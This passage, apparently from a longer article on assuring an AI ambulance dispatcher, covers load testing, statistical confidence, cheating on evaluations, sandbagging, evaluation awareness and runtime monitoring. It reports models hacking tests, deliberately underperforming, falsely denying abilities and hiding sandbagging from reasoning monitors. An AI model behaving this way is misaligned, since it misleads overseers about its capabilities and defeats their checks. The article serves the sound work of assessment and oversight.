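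The county's requirement is lenient compared with those for aircraft. At 70 calls an hour, mishandling 1 call in 1,000 means a malfunction about every 14 hours, and Butler and Finelli class anything worse than one failure in 1,000 hours as low reliability. The county might be much stricter about losing every open call at once. If it wanted at most one such collapse in 100 years of running at flood load, by the rule of three it would need 300 years of testing at that load without a collapse, or about 110 days with 1,000 copies running in parallel.

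That is feasible, but it has a different weakness. Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, and that the main doubts were now whether the test equipment worked properly and could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the simulator never produces the situation that makes the dispatcher collapse, 300 simulated years without a failure are no evidence about that situation.

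### Starting with an opinion

One reply to these results is that engineers rarely start from complete ignorance. Bayesian methods combine test results with an opinion formed beforehand. A full opinion would assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could defend one. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a partial opinion, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000. The method then uses the least favourable full opinion consistent with it.

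If she wants to show that the rate is within 1 in 1,000 and all the runs are clean, the least favourable opinion has two parts. It puts 90 per cent of the probability on a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10 per cent on a rate only just too high. After n clean runs, her confidence is

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95 per cent after 830 clean runs, compared with 2,995 by the simple formula. If she starts with only 10 per cent confidence, she needs 5,710 runs. Zhao and colleagues give a similar example, in which the aim is to show that self-driving cars cause no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality, while theirs requires 69 million with the strong opinion and 476 million with the weak one.

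The reduction in tests comes entirely from the opinion, so somebody has to justify it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that for aircraft, this is done by thoroughly examining how engineers designed and built the system. They consider this infeasible at present for machine learning, because its inner workings come from training and are too opaque. A county's confidence in a language model dispatcher is probably nearer 10 per cent than 90, so the conservative method would require more tests than the simple formula.

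Adding a simple, conventional program that raises an alarm whenever an open call has no vehicle might work better. Engineers can examine such a program fully, and Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on parts like this. The alarm would not detect an ambulance sent to the wrong address.

The method also requires much more driving than the classical one after a failure. For a stricter target than the one above, Zhao and colleagues calculate that a car with one fatal accident on its record would need 243 million miles by the classical method but 3.88 billion by theirs, even with the strong opinion.

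Another way to make the task manageable is to require less confidence at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how certifiers can't show that a new aircraft type will be safe for its whole working life, but may be able to show that a small fleet will be safe for six months. Clean flying in those months then supports confidence in the next six, with more aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this "bootstrapping" if there is good reason for confidence at the start, though they concede that the earliest users run a greater risk. The county could similarly allow 55 open calls for one winter before considering 60. But a clean winter at 55 would mainly be evidence about another winter at 55, and wouldn't replace a test at 60.

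### Why a bridge is easier to test

Engineers sometimes test a bridge by *proof loading*, which means parking lorries on it that weigh more than the traffic it will carry. If the bridge bears 120 tonnes without damage, people can be fairly confident that it will bear 100. A county uses the same reasoning when it tests its dispatcher at 60 calls in order to run it at 50.

Testing under extra load suits a bridge because weight is a single quantity, more of it is generally worse, and the bridge usually bends measurably before it breaks. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software normally has no identifiable kind of stress like weight, and doesn't get gradually worse as stress increases. It fails on particular combinations of events that nobody thought of. They regarded stress tests as more useful for finding bugs than for measuring dependability.

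Language models are perhaps more like bridges than the software of 1993 was. In most of the experiments on load, adding work made them perform worse, so a clean result at 60 calls is some evidence that a model can handle 50. However, a model's load has no good equivalent of the weight on a bridge. GPT-4o mini's collapses depended on the length of the text, not the number of rules, so a dispatcher could pass with 60 short calls and collapse with 45 long ones. The operators should therefore vary the length of the calls and the hours of running as well as the number of calls.

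The dispatcher may also fail suddenly above some threshold. If it passes at 60 and fails at 70, the threshold could be anywhere in between, so the operators can't assume that 65 is half as risky as 70. They have to test at 65 or stay at 60.

Engineers can learn a lot from one proof loading, because a bridge that bears a weight today will normally bear it tomorrow. The dispatcher needs thousands of runs, because language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, and it might get 60 calls right tonight and mishandle the same 60 tomorrow. However, an overload can permanently weaken a bridge, while the operators can delete a failed copy of the dispatcher and start another.

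### Clean results that mislead

Replaying one stormy night 2,995 times would give the operators 2,995 clean runs but very little evidence, because nearly the same thing would happen each time. Real tests are seldom this repetitive, but runs are often linked to some extent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, worked out what an assessor should believe if she suspects such a link. In one example, she is 75 per cent confident at the start that a safety system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails no more than once in 10,000. As clean tests accumulate, her confidence rises to a peak and then falls.

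A very long record without failures may mean that the system is reliable, but it may also mean that the test cases were all easy or that the judge missed the failures. In some of the scenarios that Salako and Zhao studied, a few failures would have left the assessor more confident than none. The county can check its judge by mixing some deliberately wrong dispatches into the results and counting how many the judge catches.

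A test that combines calls from three quiet days also lacks the difficulties of a flood, even though it has the right number of calls. In a flood, nine people may call about the same stranded bus, callers may not know which street they are on, and the nearest ambulance may be on the wrong side of the water.

Evidence from one setting can add some confidence about another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example for self-driving cars, with a target of at most 1 failure in 1,000 scenarios. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, confidence that the target was met was 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raised it to 89.9 per cent, and more evidence from the old setting would have added little. The calculation assumed 90 per cent confidence that the new setting was no worse for safety than the old one. No county could be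 that confident that a flood is no worse than an ordinary day, so recordings of real floods elsewhere would help it far more than extra recordings of ordinary days.

Even a well-chosen test applies only to the version of the model tested. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far a new version of a self-driving car must drive when the old one has driven 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If she is 99 per cent sure, it needs about 19 million, and if she is 80 per cent sure, about 170 million. Even 80 per cent may be too confident for a language model, since the oldest of the seven models in Kutomanov's comparison coped with the most rules. The county should require notice before the company changes the model, and should run the whole test on each new version before using it. With a hundred copies, the test takes days,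 so time is not a good reason to skip it.

### Passes won by cheating

A system can also pass a test without doing the work. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the *50 per cent time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need for the task. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the figure therefore doesn't show how long the model can keep running.

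GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

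| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the doubtful runs left METR with no data for several of the longer tasks, which are the most informative ones for a strong model. Counting those runs as failures could understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly.

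Cheating undermines the rule that a pass proves more than a failure. A clean run at 60 calls shows that the dispatcher can carry 60 only if it actually handled them. The copy could instead look up where the ambulances went, if the database that supplies the recorded calls also contains those addresses. Or it could mark calls as finished too early, so that it never had more than 50 open at once.

Neither trick requires an intention to deceive. The American standards agency NIST argues that the validity of a measurement depends on whether the model solved the task in the way the evaluator intended, not on whether it understood that it was breaking a rule. NIST describes programming agents that were supposed to fix bugs in old versions of software and instead found information about later versions in the project's history. The dispatcher would be doing something similar with the database.

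Asking the copy whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it examined tried to cheat in some of its tests of hacking skill. When researchers asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI uses a second language model to search the transcripts for cheating, which it says may miss some cases, and its staff read the transcripts by hand before it publishes a result.

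The county can make cheating harder by deleting database records of anything that happened after each recorded call began, and by having the simulator, not the dispatcher, determine when a call is over. It can also test for cheating directly. NIST mentions researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who built impossible versions of well-known tests, on which a model could succeed only by cheating. The county could similarly include a few calls in which the line goes dead before the caller gives any clue to his location. If the copy still sends an ambulance to the right house, it got the address from somewhere other than the call.

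## Can humans tell "cannot" from "will not"?

A load test shows how well the AI dispatcher handled 60 open calls, but the county wants to know how well it could have handled them. These are the same only if the AI always does its best. Otherwise, an AI that states a limit of 50 can make the test appear to confirm that limit by deliberately mishandling a few calls at 55 or 60.

Before the test, the operators might think it 50 per cent likely that the dispatcher can't safely carry more than 50 calls, 40 per cent likely that it can carry 70 and will try to, and 10 per cent likely that it can carry 70 but will fail on purpose. Then the copy fails at 60:

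| Explanation | Probability before the test | Chance of failing at 60 | Probability after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't carry more than 50 | 50% | almost 100% | 81% |
| It can carry 70 and does its best | 40% | 5% | 3% |
| It can carry 70 but fails on purpose | 10% | almost 100% | 16% |

The failure nearly rules out a dispatcher that could carry 70 and was trying to. But "cannot" is still five times as likely as "will not", as it was before the test. Repeating the test wouldn't change that ratio, because a dispatcher that cannot carry 70 and one that will not both fail almost every time.

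A clean run at 60 calls, by contrast, shows that the AI can carry 60, provided it didn't cheat, but not that it will do so in a flood. If its performance depends on something that differs between a test and a flood, it can pass any number of tests and still fail in a flood. The calculation that 2,995 clean calls support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 assumes that the AI treats test calls just like real ones.

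### Abilities that models denied having

Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't*, a blog post from 2025, describes Claude models that denied abilities they had. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether it was "physically" able to draw various things using text characters, morality aside. It said yes for a cat, a mango and two friends, but for a bomb, tear gas and death, it said it had no ability to draw at all. In about three quarters of the pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects, it claimed the ability only for the pleasant one, and in none did it claim the ability only for the unpleasant one.

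Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when asked to search the code-sharing site GitHub. It offered a list of projects about "delicious fish" but said that it couldn't search for "rotten fish". The model had no internet access, so the denial was true, but the model gave it only when the subject was unpleasant. An AI dispatcher could likewise state a real limit only when it has some other reason to decline the work.

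The third example is the closest to a load test. An early version of another Claude model could operate a computer and had browsed Wikipedia for hours in other sessions. When a researcher asked it to find photographs of the researcher online, it said it couldn't access the internet. The researcher asked what would happen if it clicked on the Firefox browser. It offered to demonstrate, then clicked on the text editor next to Firefox, though at other times it had almost always hit the right icon. One stray click could be an accident, but this one happened when the researcher was checking the model's claim, and it made the claim look true.

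Anthropic chose these examples by hand and makes no claim about how often such denials happen or why. The models are long out of date. The examples show that a language model's "can't" may depend on whether the request is welcome.

### Strategy, trained refusal and error

*Sandbagging* means performing below one's ability in a test. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reserves it for strategic underperformance, which excludes ordinary failure and refusals that come from safety training. Here it also covers a trained habit of underperforming. The county needs to know the cause because each one calls for a different remedy:

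| Why the dispatcher fails at 60 calls | What would change its failure rate |
|---|---|
| It lacks computing capacity | More machines |
| It underestimates its capacity and cuts its work short | Correct information about its capacity |
| Training has taught it to avoid some kinds of work | A different wording or subject |
| It fails in order to get something | Different consequences |

Researchers first showed in 2024 that language models could sandbag strategically. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) summarizes three early experiments. Van der Weij and colleagues found that leading models could do badly on selected tests when instructed to. Tice and colleagues recovered hidden abilities by adding random noise to a model. Meinke and colleagues found that, in contrived scenarios, some models underperformed strategically as part of wider scheming.

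*Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, October 2026) gave the open model Kimi K2.6 a reason to score low. The researchers prompted it to secretly pursue a goal, then asked it ordinary questions about data analysis. It never sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) on the plain questions. It sandbagged on 43 per cent of questions when each came with a note saying that the question was part of a test for dangerous abilities, and that a high score would count as a sign that the model could sabotage research.

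The model's written reasoning helps to explain why the figure wasn't higher. In about half of the runs, the model expressed doubt about the note and then nearly always answered honestly. When it accepted the note, it nearly always sandbagged. After the researchers trained it on invented documents that supported the note, the doubts almost disappeared, and it sandbagged on 96 per cent of the questions.

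The researchers had prompted Kimi K2.6 to have a hidden goal, so this doesn't show that it would sandbag if left alone. They had first looked for models that would fake good behaviour without such a prompt, and found none among 13 open models. Most of those models either declined to misbehave out of honesty or misbehaved while recognising that they were in a test. Still, the experiment shows what strategic failure looks like from outside. The model's performance changed with the consequences of scoring well, even though the questions and its ability stayed the same.

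A model's ordinary errors can easily look like scheming. In 2026 an independent researcher collected 67,221 answers from 11 models, threatening their survival in some of the prompts to see whether they would scheme. Eight models did much worse in the main threat condition, but an automated judge classed less than 2.5 per cent of the answers as scheming. The models did worse mainly because the researcher had added an instruction to the threats, telling them to answer every question and never claim that they had too little information. The threats made almost no difference without that instruction, and the same eight models also got worse when it accompanied a harmless note about a quality audit.

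DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, normally recognised every unanswerable question in the test. Under both the threat and the instruction, it recognised only 15.7 per cent and mostly made up answers to the rest. The figure for scheming is rough, because the judge and a simpler detector hardly ever flagged the same answers. But the experiment gives the county good reason to read its own standing instructions before suspecting the AI of bluffing. An order to assign a vehicle to every call within a minute could lead a busy dispatcher to invent an address for a caller who hasn't given one yet.

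There is strong evidence that models can fail on purpose, but only limited evidence that they do so in ordinary work, without a prompt that gives them a motive. If a dispatcher's "cannot" is false, a trained habit or a mistake is probably more likely than deliberate failure.

### Changing what the AI is told

The Kimi K2.6 experiment suggests a test for the dispatcher. The operators can vary the machines a copy has and, separately, the information it receives about them. The table below gives invented numbers of malfunctions in 10,000 calls, with 60 open at a time, for two possible dispatchers:

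| Actual capacity | Capacity stated in the prompt | Dispatcher that lacks capacity | Dispatcher that responds to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 25 | 25 |
| Doubled | Doubled | 2 | 2 |
| Doubled | Normal | 2 | 25 |
| Normal | Doubled | 25 | 2 |

The two dispatchers look identical in the first two rows, which show what the county would see if it simply refused or granted the request, but they differ in the last two.

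A dispatcher that responds to the prompt may be misjudging how much room it has, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did inside Devin, rather than making a threat. To look for a motive, the operators would have to give every copy the same stated capacity and tell only some of them that the equipment budget is closed.

Such a test fails if the AI doesn't believe what it reads. Kimi K2.6 often treated the note about dangerous abilities as a trick, and a dispatcher might do the same with a message about the budget. Haroen and colleagues used training to make the note more believable, but warn that a model may still not believe it. They therefore treat a change in behaviour as evidence of a hidden motive, but don't assume there is no such motive if behaviour stays the same. Their training also often damaged the models' reasoning until they added a step to protect it. In a load test, such damage could itself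 cause the failure at 60 calls.

Forensic neuropsychologists use a different method for patients who may be exaggerating memory loss. They ask multiple-choice questions. On 100 questions with two options each, someone who remembers nothing will get about 50 right by guessing. The chance of getting 35 or fewer is about 2 in 1,000. A patient who scores that low probably knows many of the right answers and is avoiding them.

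The method may not carry over well to language models. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, small models told to underperform favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than systematically avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that one of them, Llama-3-8B, chose option E or F about 58 per cent of the time. That pattern could itself be a warning sign. The larger problem for the county is that most dispatching isn't multiple choice. The operators could ask the AI which of two ambulances is nearer, but they can't compare a forgotten call or a late answer with a guessing rate.

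### An auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could identify sandbagging models. The researchers came from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to decide which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

Two of the models were sandbaggers. The red team made them by *password-locking*, or training a model to do badly unless a particular marker appears in its input. The red team could prove that the ability was still there by adding the marker, but the county has no such marker for its dispatcher. The other three models were harmless, though two had odd habits that might arouse suspicion.

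The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, change their prompts and examine their internal workings, but it could not train them. It then had another 80 hours in which it could. Its judgement counted as correct if it put the probability of sandbagging at 90 per cent or more for a sandbagger, or at 50 per cent or less for a harmless model.

| Model | What it really was | Verdict without training | Verdict with training |
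|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Harmless small model that looked larger | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The blue team got one model right out of five without training and two with it. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the worse of the two sandbaggers. The extreme percentages may partly reflect the rules, which rewarded confident accusations.

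The red team's efforts to hide the sandbagging made it much harder to detect. In an earlier practice game, the sandbaggers were cruder and the harmless models had no odd habits. The blue team caught one sandbagger, somewhat suspected the other and accused none of the harmless models. The final game therefore fairly represents the case of a malicious developer who wants to fool the inspectors. Sandbagging that arises accidentally in training might be easier to find.

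### Transcripts and probes

Reading transcripts is the most natural method for the county, since it already keeps records of every call, but this method worked badly in the final game. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers because its mistakes looked like those of an ordinary weak model. In one case, Cedar counted 8 musical instruments in a list of 11, but counted 11 when the marker was in the input.

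Some harmless models also appeared to be sandbagging. An AI tool that analysed Baobab's transcripts reported strong evidence of it, partly because Baobab scored 49.9 per cent on a science test, which the tool considered suspiciously close to half. Yew was a copy of a small model that the blue team already had and knew to be harmless, with extra parts that only made it look larger. The team expected a larger model to do better and became suspicious when Yew didn't. If operators need an AI to handle 70 calls and it honestly says its limit is 50, they could just as easily suspect it of bad faith.

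The team also tried 16 different standing instructions, including Bible verses, to see whether any would raise a model's score. Some raised the harmless models' scores at least as much as the sandbaggers'. So if a new prompt takes the dispatcher from 50 calls to 60, the county has a better prompt, but the gain doesn't show that the AI was holding back.

A *probe* is a simple statistical classifier that reads the numbers inside a model while it works. The blue team trained its probes on examples of models playing honest or dishonest characters. On many tests, the probes gave clearly higher deception readings for Cedar than for the harmless comparison model. Later analysis showed that Cedar's readings were also higher when it was sandbagging than when the marker had unlocked its ability, even among questions with the same result.

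This was better evidence than the transcripts, but the team didn't trust it enough to act on it. The probes also gave false alarms on Baobab's harmless habits and didn't work on Oak at all. After the game, Taylor and colleagues added noise to the sandbaggers' internal numbers, hoping to disrupt whatever held them back. With noise, Cedar's and Oak's best scores were on average 9 per cent above normal on tasks where they sandbagged and 4 per cent above normal where they didn't, a gap too small to show that a model is sandbagging.

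A probe on the dispatcher would also be hard to calibrate, because the operators would have to set its normal level at loads where they trust the AI, such as 40 calls. At 60 calls the text is longer and the work is different, so the readings could rise for reasons unrelated to deception.

### Training on one correct demonstration

*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The blue team's most successful method was to train the suspect model repeatedly on one correct solution from a stronger model. This raised Cedar's scores above the level it reached with the marker, which is how the team caught it. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on the hacking tasks. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. A single demonstration of the task was enough to restore full performance in both sandbaggers.

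However, the training also raised the scores of some harmless models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, so the blue team kept accusing it. In noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly perfect scores because their opponent always replied in the same way, so they could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. The gain was also a poor measure of how much a real sandbagger had been holding back. The marker raised Oak's score by only 13 points, much less than the training did.

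Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. That may be enough for the county, which mainly wants a dispatcher that can carry 70 calls. If training produces one, the operators don't need to know whether the old version was holding back or the training taught it something new, but they do have to repeat the whole load test on the trained copy.

The success is somewhat uncertain because both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same original model, and password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform in pursuit of a goal. A model could also perform well during training and go back to sandbagging on other work.

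### A demonstration at 70 calls

To use this method, the county needs an example of someone handling 70 open calls correctly. There may not be one, since its human dispatchers have never done it. Taylor and colleagues recognise the same problem in open-ended work such as research, where nobody may be able to produce a perfect example.

The operators have many good examples with 40 open calls. Training on those might help a dispatcher that holds back in general. But a dispatcher that holds back only above 50 calls would be more like Oak, which sandbagged on one kind of task. When the researchers trained Oak on other tasks, its hacking score barely changed.

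Engineers could try to build a demonstration by simulating a flood with 70 open calls, pausing it, and spending a week working out where each ambulance should have gone. Seven copies of the AI, handling ten calls each, would produce a first draft, though somebody would have to fix the cases in which two copies sent the same ambulance. Each decision would have to use only what the callers had said by that moment, or the training would teach the AI to rely on information it won't have. The results in noughts and crosses are a reason to test the trained copy on floods other than the one in the demonstration.

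If nobody can build a demonstration, the developer could use reinforcement learning, in which the simulator scores the model's own attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. This can work only if the model sometimes performs well at 70 calls, because otherwise there are no good attempts to reinforce.

If the dispatcher still fails at 60 calls after such training, that is better evidence for "cannot" than the first failure was, provided the training would have worked on a dispatcher that was holding back. The county can check this at a load it knows the dispatcher can handle. The dispatcher handles 40 calls every day, so the company could password-lock a copy to fail above 30 and see whether the training restores it to 40.

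If training restored nine out of ten copies that were holding back, and rarely improved one with a real limit, continued failure would raise the odds of "cannot" against "will not" from 5 to 1 to about 50 to 1. This holds only if an AI with its own reason to fail would respond like the password-locked copies, which nobody has shown. The county would also need the company's help, because most customers can only send requests to a model on the developer's machines, whereas the blue team had complete copies of its models.

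### Can the AI tell that it is in a test?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. An AI that behaves well in tests but badly in real floods needs this ability or some other signal that distinguishes tests from real floods. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the flagship model it released in September, suggests that recent models often recognise tests.

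Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined Astra for OpenAI. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6 per cent of samples at the highest reasoning setting and 41.1 per cent at the next setting down, the latter compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its real tendencies in either direction, because of this awareness and because Apollo had little time for testing.

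More realistic tests don't entirely solve the problem. OpenAI took 54,218 real programming tasks from its own employees and had Astra continue each one with simulated tools. In 9.6 per cent of them, Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only what the models wrote down, so they would miss any case where a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

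A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't prove that it behaves differently when it isn't. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can also be wrong about whether it is being tested. AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models incorrectly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions. A dispatcher that mistook a real flood for a drill might be as dangerous as one that behaved well only in drills.

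Extra load may itself reveal to the AI that it is being tested. A dispatcher that normally carries 40 calls and suddenly receives 60 has good reason to suspect an exercise, however realistic the callers sound. Shadow operation is harder to recognise because the calls are live, but it normally goes no higher than 40. Operators will therefore struggle to test the AI at the loads they worry about under conditions it can't easily distinguish from ordinary work.

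### OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI writes that it would be hard to tell from a model's actions alone whether it had failed on purpose or lacked the ability. The model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it generates before it answers, may provide more evidence. In the Kimi K2.6 experiment, this reasoning showed whether the model believed the note about dangerous abilities.

To see how far such reasoning can be trusted, OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Both models' scores fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. Another model then looked for signs of sandbagging in their reasoning on the questions they had got wrong because of the instruction. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly every case by GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. On a set of programming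 tasks, it caught none of Astra's sandbagging.

OpenAI also tried the first layer of the monitoring system it uses in practice. This layer checks the model's actions as well as its reasoning for misbehaviour in general. On the knowledge test, it caught almost none of the sandbagging by either model. On the programming tasks, it caught 2.1 per cent of Astra's sandbagging when Astra was instructed to avoid detection, and less than half when it wasn't. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

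The researchers had instructed Astra to sandbag, so this is evidence that it can, but not that it does so by choice. On the knowledge test, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning did not make it hide the sandbagging. But in a separate hacking experiment, the same kind of information made it write less reasoning, and the monitor caught fewer of its attacks.

Some evidence also suggests that Astra can't hide long reasoning. OpenAI asked it to solve difficult mathematics problems secretly while it worked on software, and a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions always detected this. So if a model needed a long calculation to decide when and how to fail, its written reasoning might reveal that. But Astra can do more without writing anything down than earlier models could. AISI estimates that, with no written reasoning, Astra can solve about half of the competition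 problems that take a person 31 minutes. The equivalent time for GPT-5.6 Sol is under 4 minutes. AISI warns, however, that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

A dispatcher could deliberately fail the county's load test by making very few mistakes. In OpenAI's experiment, the models had to get about 16 more questions wrong in every 100. The county allows four malfunctions in 10,000 calls, so sending five ambulances to the wrong street would be enough to confirm a false limit. Someone who carefully read all 10,000 transcripts would have only those five mistakes to judge, and an honest dispatcher near its limit would make the same kind of mistakes.

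## What can independent monitoring add while the system is in use?

If a county uses an AI to dispatch ambulances, operators can count each one sent to the wrong house during real work as a malfunction, without first settling whether the AI couldn't find the right house or wouldn't. A model that performs well only in tests gains nothing by recognising them here, because this monitoring doesn't rely on tests. However, the county learns only about loads it actually meets, and a patient has already suffered from each malfunction it counts.

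Monitoring is *independent* if the AI neither writes the record nor supplies the measure of success.

### Records that the AI doesn't write

In its daily evening report, the dispatcher might state that it took 960 calls, sent a vehicle to each and got crews to patients in nine minutes on average. If it lost track of 11 calls, they would be missing from both the total and the failures. It might also time each response from when it opened a case file, rather than when the telephone rang, to when it marked the crew as arrived.

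The telephone network keeps its own count of the calls and records when each one began. Satellite receivers on board record where and when each ambulance stopped. Crews write down whether the address was right, and the hospital notes when the patient arrived. If the network passed on 971 calls and the AI reports 960, the operators know that 11 are missing without asking the AI.

These records have gaps too. A receiver shows that an ambulance stopped in Mill Lane, but not that the patient was in Mill Road. The crew's log would show the mistake, though crews probably write less during a flood, when the county most needs their notes. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that logging may be a critical function, because investigators need the logs after a failure. They mention Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, whose faults were very hard to prove. Courts had convicted branch managers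 of theft based on its figures.

The operators can also insert test calls with known correct answers among the real ones. For example, an actor reports chest pain at an address the operators chose, and the operators check which vehicle the AI assigns and where it is sent. Software between the AI and the crews holds the order back so that no ambulance leaves. The actors and stories have to vary, or the AI may be able to tell the test calls from real ones.

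With one inserted test call every 15 minutes, or 96 a day, a dispatcher that mishandled 1 call in 1,000 would fail a test call about once every ten days. Inserted calls are therefore a slow way to measure a low failure rate, and they add to the load. But if the dispatcher began sending every ambulance to the wrong caller, an inserted call would reveal it within 15 minutes.

### Timers and simple checks

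A *heartbeat* is a signal that a program sends every few seconds to show that it is still running. A *watchdog timer* counts down and restarts the program, or raises an alarm, unless the program resets it in time. Both catch a crash or a freeze within seconds, but they don't detect wrong decisions from a dispatcher that is still responding quickly. A poorly designed heartbeat can also miss a freeze if one part of the software keeps sending it after the language model has stopped answering. It is safer to reset the timer only when a call moves forward, for instance when the dispatcher assigns it a vehicle.

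Response times also help test the AI's request for twice the computing capacity, since a shortage would make its answers late. If the answers take as long with 45 calls open as with 30, the machines are probably not what limits the dispatcher at those loads. A meter can also show how busy the processors are. If they are 45 per cent busy with 40 open calls and their use rises in proportion, they will be about 79 per cent busy with 70. Queues could then form at busy moments, but that hardly justifies doubling the capacity. The company that runs the machines usually owns this meter and may also sell the extra capacity, so it may have a financial interest in a high reading.

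Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding an AI component with *guards*, conventional programs that check its actions against safety rules while it runs. They give the example of an unmanned aircraft that must stay within a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can tell when the aircraft is about to leave, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back, so nobody has to trust the AI to do either.

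Guards are much weaker when they depend on the AI's own model of the world. A program can easily check that the dispatcher chose the free vehicle nearest the address it recorded. If the dispatcher misheard the address, the program will approve the wrong ambulance. The guard needs its own source for the address, such as the phone network's location for the caller. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest changing the task so that a guard becomes possible, as when planners give a driverless bus its own track. The county could similarly have callers confirm the address by pressing a key.

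A guard can also cause trouble by intervening too readily. Bloomfield and Rushby describe self-driving cars that must choose a worse manoeuvre because the best one would set off the emergency brakes. If the county's guard takes a call away from the AI when it hasn't assigned a vehicle within 60 seconds, an AI trained to avoid such interventions may assign any vehicle, suitable or not, just before the limit.

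More sources of information help only if someone has decided what to do when they disagree. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. The car classified her as a vehicle, then as something else, then as a bicycle, and because the label kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path.

### Handing over to a simpler system

*Runtime assurance* goes further than checking single actions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its best-known form, the *Simplex architecture*. A primary controller, such as a neural network or a human pilot, does the work and may be too complicated to verify. A monitor checks whether the system is about to cross a safety boundary. If it is, a backup controller that is simple enough to verify takes over.

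The backup has to take over early enough to prevent a failure. A car one metre from a wall at 50 kilometres an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't brake in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines *recoverable* states as those from which the backup can keep the system within its safety limits from then on. A common method is to switch to the backup before the system reaches the edge of that set, with a margin based on how fast the system's state can change between two checks.

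According to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the rule for switching is the hardest part to design, because it requires a clear line between safe and unsafe states. For a car, engineers can calculate that line from speed and braking distance. The county has no equations for this and would have to use rough signs, such as the number of callers who have waited two minutes without a vehicle.

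The backup can be much less capable than the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup only has to maintain or restore safety. For the county, it could be a short program that sends the nearest free ambulance to each caller's phone location, while human dispatchers handle calls without a location. This would waste ambulances on minor injuries such as sprained ankles, but it would be adequate for an hour.

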